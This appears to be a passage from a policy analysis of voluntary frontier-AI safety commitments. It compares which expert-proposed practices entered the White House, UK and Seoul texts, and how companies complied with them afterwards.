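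The White House column broadly matches the expert ratings, covering six of the nine highest-rated statements in some form and none of the other eight. But company staff made up about half of the respondents, so a high rating partly measures what companies would accept. The pledges also omit pausing and pre-training risk assessment, though more than 90 per cent of respondents supported each, so expert support was not enough to get a practice included.

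The British column fits the cost explanation better. The government could include unpopular practices, such as registering training runs, because no company had to promise anything. When companies had to make promises at Seoul, most of those practices disappeared or became weaker.

In its annual report for 2023, GovAI said that policymakers in the EU and the UK had widely received the survey results, but did not mention the White House in that passage. The same report describes meetings with policymakers in Washington, so GovAI had no general reason to leave out American contacts. The omission is slight evidence against the idea that the survey influenced the July list. It is consistent with the closer British match, but that match is also weak evidence because of the survey's mixed origins.

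### Licences and prior approval

The survey covered only what companies should do, so it did not test proposals for new laws. One of the most ambitious appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as the White House list. The paper gave three reasons why frontier models might need special regulation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and the abilities can spread quickly.

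"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed bodies to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were doing, and some way to enforce the standards. Regulators might punish companies that broke the rules, or require a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly to develop one. Licensing lets a regulator act before any harm occurs rather than after a breach, which matters most when a company cannot undo a release.

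Anderljung and colleagues warned that a badly designed system could stifle innovation. They also acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulation, so a regulator could not yet use it to decide who needed a licence. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom they thanked for feedback, objected more strongly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to obtain a licence. This is a serious objection to licensing development, which could keep new firms out, but a weaker one to licensing only the deployment of models with demonstrated dangerous abilities.

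Some people in the industry supported at least discussing the idea. Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May. Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, though being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

The paper also proposed minimum safety standards, under which companies would assess risks, let outside experts examine their models, use the results to decide on deployment, and respond to new information afterwards. The British government's document includes similar versions of all four standards but leaves out the paper's means of enforcing them.

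Licensing was probably left out because it needs legislation. The White House wrote that managing the risks of AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and companies could not create a regulator by signing a pledge. They could have promised not to release a model without a government's consent, but that would have given officials control over their product launches. The British government also wanted to avoid rules that would hold back innovation.

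### A pause that rivals would join

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. During the pause, developers would agree on safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would be told of the result and pause related work too. They would all resume once adequate protections were in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or the law.

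A pause triggered by a failed test has a clearer purpose than one with a fixed length, and a company is more likely to stop if its rivals stop too. But competition authorities may object when rivals agree to hold back their products. Such an agreement also gives companies a reason to avoid tests they might fail, and it doesn't restrain developers that refuse to join.

Even sympathetic experts were divided in the GovAI survey. While 92 per cent agreed that a company should pause its own dangerous work, only 42 per cent agreed that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models. A coordinated pause requires rivals to share this information. At a workshop held alongside the survey, participants named competition law and the incentive to race among the main obstacles to better practices.

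The British and Seoul texts include only the part of the proposal that a company can carry out alone. The UK government suggested preparing to pause, and the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Neither text includes a provision for companies to stop because a rival has found a danger.

Alaga and Schuett published their scheme in the autumn of 2023, too late for the White House list, though officials could have known about the March letter. The cost to companies and the problem with competition law better explain why the idea was still missing at Seoul. The British government thanked the Future of Life Institute, among other organisations, for helping with its document, but the document does not include the institute's best-known demand.

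### Limits on computing power

Researchers who want to regulate AI often start with computing power, because a company can estimate before training how much it will use. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very high threshold for computing power as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous. They warned that better data and algorithms could produce an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would gradually become less useful.

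Some proposals went beyond reporting. In the GovAI survey, 80 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should increase the computing power for their largest training runs only gradually, and one suggested considering caps on model size. A cap would directly limit how fast a company could improve its products, whereas reporting mainly requires it to do paperwork and give up some secrecy.

None of the three texts contains a limit, and only the British document asks companies to report compute. The burden on signatories best explains the missing limits. It explains less well why the White House list doesn't ask for reporting, because the same administration made reporting compulsory three months later. Officials may have preferred to require the information by law, or may not have settled the details by July.

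GovAI also said that the US government was exploring the customer checks that Egan and Heim had proposed in 2023 for companies that rent out computing power. As evidence, it linked to a January 2021 executive order that had already proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud services to prevent cyberattacks. Egan and Heim therefore adapted an existing government idea to AI, so the example is weak evidence that their research influenced the government.

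### Rules for publishing weights

Published weights, like stolen ones, are beyond their developer's control. In the GovAI survey, 84 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should not publish the weights of powerful models unless they could show that doing so was sufficiently safe. But 14 per cent disagreed, one of the highest levels of disagreement with any statement. The researchers changed the statement's short title from "no open-sourcing" to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misunderstandings.

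Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders find flaws and hold developers to account. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer open or closed release. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the White House signatories had no common position on the issue, since Meta published some of its most advanced models while most of the others were more reluctant to do so.

The gap most likely exists because the companies disagreed. Supporters of closed models would have been satisfied only by a pledge strict enough to stop Meta from publishing its model weights. A pledge that Meta could easily sign would have changed nothing. The problem remained at the Seoul summit, where the signatories included Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, both of which also published weights.

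The UK government did advise companies to consider the risks of open release, while acknowledging that the benefits, including those for safety research, might sometimes outweigh them. GovAI had published a long report on the subject about a month earlier, and policymakers in Europe and the US took an interest in it, according to GovAI's annual report. The government's advice makes some of the same points as GovAI's report on open release, but so did almost everyone in the debate, and the two share no unusual detail that would suggest GovAI was the source.

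The Seoul commitments cover open release indirectly. Publishing weights is one way to deploy a model, and companies may define their thresholds partly by how they deploy. A company would therefore have to keep the weights private if it concluded that publishing them would push the risk above its threshold, but could otherwise publish them.

### Boards and internal auditors

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works. It is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board, so the board does not depend on managers to assess their own performance. In the GovAI survey, 86 per cent of respondents wanted AI companies to have such a team, and 81 per cent wanted a board risk committee. Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that the companies had either for AI risks.

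The White House list includes nothing about boards. The UK government suggested that a company's board might approve its scaling policy, and that companies separate risk management roles so that staff could check one another. At Seoul, companies promised to assign roles and review their "internal accountability and governance frameworks", but they could keep that promise without having an audit team or a board committee.

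Companies could have promised these measures without a new law and at little cost. The measures may have been left out more because they were unfamiliar than because companies resisted them. A quarter of the survey's respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the standard approach in large companies. The July 2023 pledges also focused on models, and their drafters may not have considered how companies make decisions.

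### Employees who report dangers

A company's staff may know about a failed safety test long before a regulator does. Anderljung and colleagues therefore listed whistleblower protections as one way to get information to regulators. GovAI's list of 50 statements omitted them, though one respondent suggested adding them.

None of the three texts protects employees who raise concerns. The UK government suggested that companies give outside security researchers a legal "safe harbour" when they report vulnerabilities, but did not extend this to staff. The White House pledge on model weights calls for programmes to detect insider threats. Companies need these programmes to guard against theft, but without separate whistleblower protection, staff may fear being treated as a threat for passing on a safety report.

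Giving staff a legal right to sue over retaliation takes legislation, but a company can promise not to retaliate without a new law. Low public attention probably did more than the need for legislation to keep whistleblower protections out of the 2023 commitments. In May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. In June, after the companies had agreed to the Seoul text, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

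### Paying for harm

Liability rules determine when a company must compensate people harmed by its product. Supporters argue that a company facing large claims will take care even where regulators don't know which precautions to require. But a catastrophe could cost more than a company owns, and a court may find it hard to divide the blame between a developer and a criminal who misused its model. Participants in GovAI's workshop added that companies might avoid looking for dangers, or disclosing them, if the findings could become evidence in a lawsuit.

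The March 2023 open letter called for liability for harm caused by AI, watermarking, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and a system of independent auditing. Only watermarking reached the White House list. Officials and companies who read the letter would have seen all four proposals together, so exposure to the letter can't explain why only watermarking was adopted. Watermarking was less expensive than the other three and needed no new law.

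Liability is also poorly suited to a voluntary pledge, because legislatures and courts decide who owes compensation. Companies could have accepted liability by contract or bought insurance to compensate victims, but they had little reason to take on costs they could not predict. Existing liability law still applied to them.

### What later became law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model weights and what red-teaming had found. They also had to report very large computing clusters. The threshold for training runs was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Belfield later suggested that companies disclose how much of this data they train on, so in this case research followed policy. The order asked officials to study open release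 but did not restrict it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations carry systemic risk. Developers must notify the European Commission of these models and assess and reduce the risk. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. In its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in managing risks. They may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This requirement is close to the GovAI statement on alignment techniques and stricter than anything in the three earlier texts. The code also covers board oversight and protecting staff from retaliation.

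California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives victims no new right to compensation. A broader Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let the state sue developers over serious harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

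New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

None of these measures requires a licence, caps computing power, makes rivals pause together or generally bans publishing the weights of powerful models. Licensing requires legislation, but that only partly explains why the voluntary texts left it out, because legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany could have enacted it and chose reporting and published safety plans instead.

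## What companies did after signing

Researchers achieve little by getting a sentence into a pledge if the companies then ignore it. The White House set up no way to check what its signatories did, so most of the evidence comes from academics, campaigners and journalists who compared companies' public documents with their promises.

### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen White House signatories on documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. For each of the thirty indicators, a company got one point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team did not count leaks or press reports, so a company could get a lower score by not publishing what it had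 done.

The companies' average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), one point ahead of Anthropic. Google scored 76.7 per cent and Microsoft 73.3. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither pass automatically |
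| Public reports | 64% | All 16 report capabilities, 5 report safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Wording so broad that scorers accepted a low minimum |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 companies share non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 7 show internal red-teaming, 2 cover every listed danger |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None was found to help citizens understand AI |
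| Bounties for reported flaws | 34% | 8 companies score zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Lowest average on either figure |

The high score for marking AI-made material is partly an artefact of the scoring method. A company that makes no sound or images automatically gets four of the thirty points, and these were Apple's only points. Among the eight companies that do make such material, the average was 83.9 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

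Wang and colleagues give two different averages for model weight security because they score Palantir zero in one passage and full marks in another. Both averages probably reflect a lack of disclosure as much as poor security, since companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. The researchers accept this, but point out that for each of the three indicators, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably say more without helping anyone steal their weights.

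Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on bounties, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has to advertise the reward. Some companies also claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta said it had shared information with others by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting.

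By the end of 2024, nine of the sixteen companies had published no adequate evidence of red-teaming their own models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the dangers on the list. This is disappointing, because the pledge could have spread the leading firms' methods to the rest.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Two months is too short to explain a gap that size, since both groups had more than fifteen months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation. It signed in July but scored only 36.7 per cent, below the September average, while the other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum by 2024, averaged 74.4 per cent. Inflection is only one case,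 and an unusual one because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, but it suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed. Naver and Magic followed later in 2024. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, and G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week. xAI released a draft that month and a final version in August. By the end of the summit, about ten of the twenty signatories had a framework and one had a draft.

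By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, including Nvidia, which had joined the list only that February. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories still had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing AI governance or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices.

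A published framework may also lack parts that the Seoul text seems to call for. METR found thresholds based on a model's capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Companies at Seoul could choose other kinds of threshold, so this is not necessarily a breach. Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights, but only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

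### What the frameworks commit companies to

Another group of researchers graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions, and the four areas count equally. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

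The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored 34, OpenAI 33 and Cohere, the lowest, 8. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion. (One of their tables gives 51, apparently because it uses a lower figure for one of the four areas.) Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use, though a firm whose models are not very capable may give up little by making a promise, and what works for one company may not suit another.

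The gap is widest in governance, where a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75 per cent, but the median score is 20. Most experts in GovAI's survey had supported internal audit teams, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for them. Banks and airlines have had such teams for decades, so immature science doesn't explain the zeros. It is a better explanation for the low scores on risk analysis, because nobody yet knows how to estimate many of these risks.

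The criteria come from later work by Siméon Campos and colleagues. His 2023 complaint about missing probabilities still held, because no company defined its acceptable risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. Readers who reject the comparison with nuclear power will find the scores too harsh, and the graders call their standard aspirational. They also disclosed that their organisation had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent.

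Vague wording causes a more practical problem than a low score, because it can leave outsiders unable to show that a company broke its commitment, however bad its decision. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considered the risks "material and unjustifiable". If a test showed that a model could help a novice make a weapon and xAI left the model running, it would not have broken this commitment, since it had promised only that it might act, and only if it judged the risk unjustifiable.

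Other frameworks depend on what competitors do. Meta's thresholds apply where a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, so a model that meets a threshold might stop meeting it once a rival releases something similar. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. An outsider would therefore also need to know about other companies' models to judge whether either company had complied.

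Companies can also change their policies. xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks, according to evidence the graders cite, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. Anthropic has been more open about its changes, including a large one in February 2026, but METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards, so anyone alleging a breach would first have to establish which version applied at the time.

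Governments at Seoul asked for published frameworks partly so that others could hold companies to account, and a framework that permits nearly any decision is of little use for that. There is still a reasonable case for flexibility, because companies are still learning what to test for and a rule that looked sensible in 2023 may be useless two years later. The graders accept that loose frameworks may suit companies that are experimenting.

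### Grades from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. They also thought these frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The highest grade any of the nine companies got for its framework alone was a B−, and two companies failed.

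Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

The index's grades combine many factors, including documented harms and preparations for severe failures, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). An F therefore does not mean that a company broke a pledge. The institute also has its own position on AI, and it organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause. The index's rankings differ from those of the framework study, in which Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, because that study assessed only the wording of the frameworks. The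 institute also surveys companies, which partly makes up for the limits of public documents. Five companies took part in the survey for the previous edition, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described their participation as a win for transparency.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute over one Google model shows how hard it is to establish a breach even when the facts are mostly agreed. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI (2025) published the letter, which called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust" and based the charge on paragraph VIII of the commitments.

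Google released the model free to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety test information. According to a PauseAI timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics believed Google had violated both the White House and the Seoul promises. Google published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

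A company spokesperson told TIME that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This reply was about testing, but the lawmakers had complained about disclosure. It did name one of the outside testers, which was part of what they wanted to know.

Paragraph VIII is a weak basis for the accusation. It commits companies to explain the role of outsiders, but it sets no deadline and does not require a separate explanation for each model, so Google could argue that a general account, or one published a month late, was enough. Paragraph VII and the preamble, which also cover public reporting, set no dates either.

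The critics had a better case under the White House commitments, in which Google promised a report, including the safety evaluations, on every significant new model it released to the public. The exemption for weaker models did little to help Google, because the company advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The commitments also do not exempt experimental releases. Calling a release experimental might excuse a missing report if only a few hundred testers were using the model, but it is a weak excuse when anyone can use the model.

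Even so, the White House set no deadline, and Google did eventually publish. On the fairest reading, Google went about three weeks without doing what it had promised in 2023, but it probably did not break the letter of paragraph VIII. A short rule such as "publish the report on the day of release" would have removed the ambiguity.

### Whether companies would have done it anyway

These scores don't show what signing changed. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and their search covered actions since the start of 2023, so a signatory could earn points for actions it began months before the pledge. A better test would score signatories and similar non-signatories on their practices in June 2023 and at the end of 2024, then compare how much each group improved. Even then, signing might not explain the difference, because the companies most willing to sign may have been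 the ones already planning to improve.

The White House scores suggest that many companies did what suited them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations, which may put customers off. Some of the best performance came from practices that predate the commitments, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for self-copying. On this evidence, the commitments did not change companies' conduct much, though they may have discouraged companies from dropping existing practices.

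Signing at Seoul probably had more effect, at least on when companies published. Three frameworks came before the summit, though Google DeepMind's may have anticipated it, and Magic published its policy months before it signed. But five of the others published within about a week of one another, just before the deadline they had accepted, which would be unlikely if they had been working to their own timetables. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy in 2023, but wrote its own framework after Seoul.

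The deadline may only have brought forward documents that companies would have needed soon anyway. The European Union was drafting its code of practice at the time, and Californian legislators had already tried once to require safety plans. Companies' internal records would help settle this. The Seoul commitments deserve less credit if Amazon or Microsoft had a draft framework before May 2024 than if work began in the weeks after the summit.

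A comparison with companies that never signed is less favourable to the pledge. By the time the graders examined the frameworks, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, but none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had. Alibaba and DeepSeek, Chinese companies that had not signed, had not published one either. Signing therefore made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Outside China, nearly every leading developer had signed, which leaves hardly anyone to compare the signatories with.

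Legislation may have driven later improvements more than the pledge did. The Future of Life Institute found that companies expanded their frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines approached, more than a year after the Seoul deadline. Its reviewers said that four leading companies weakened or dropped their commitments to pause over the same period, although all four had accepted the Seoul text's promise to stop.
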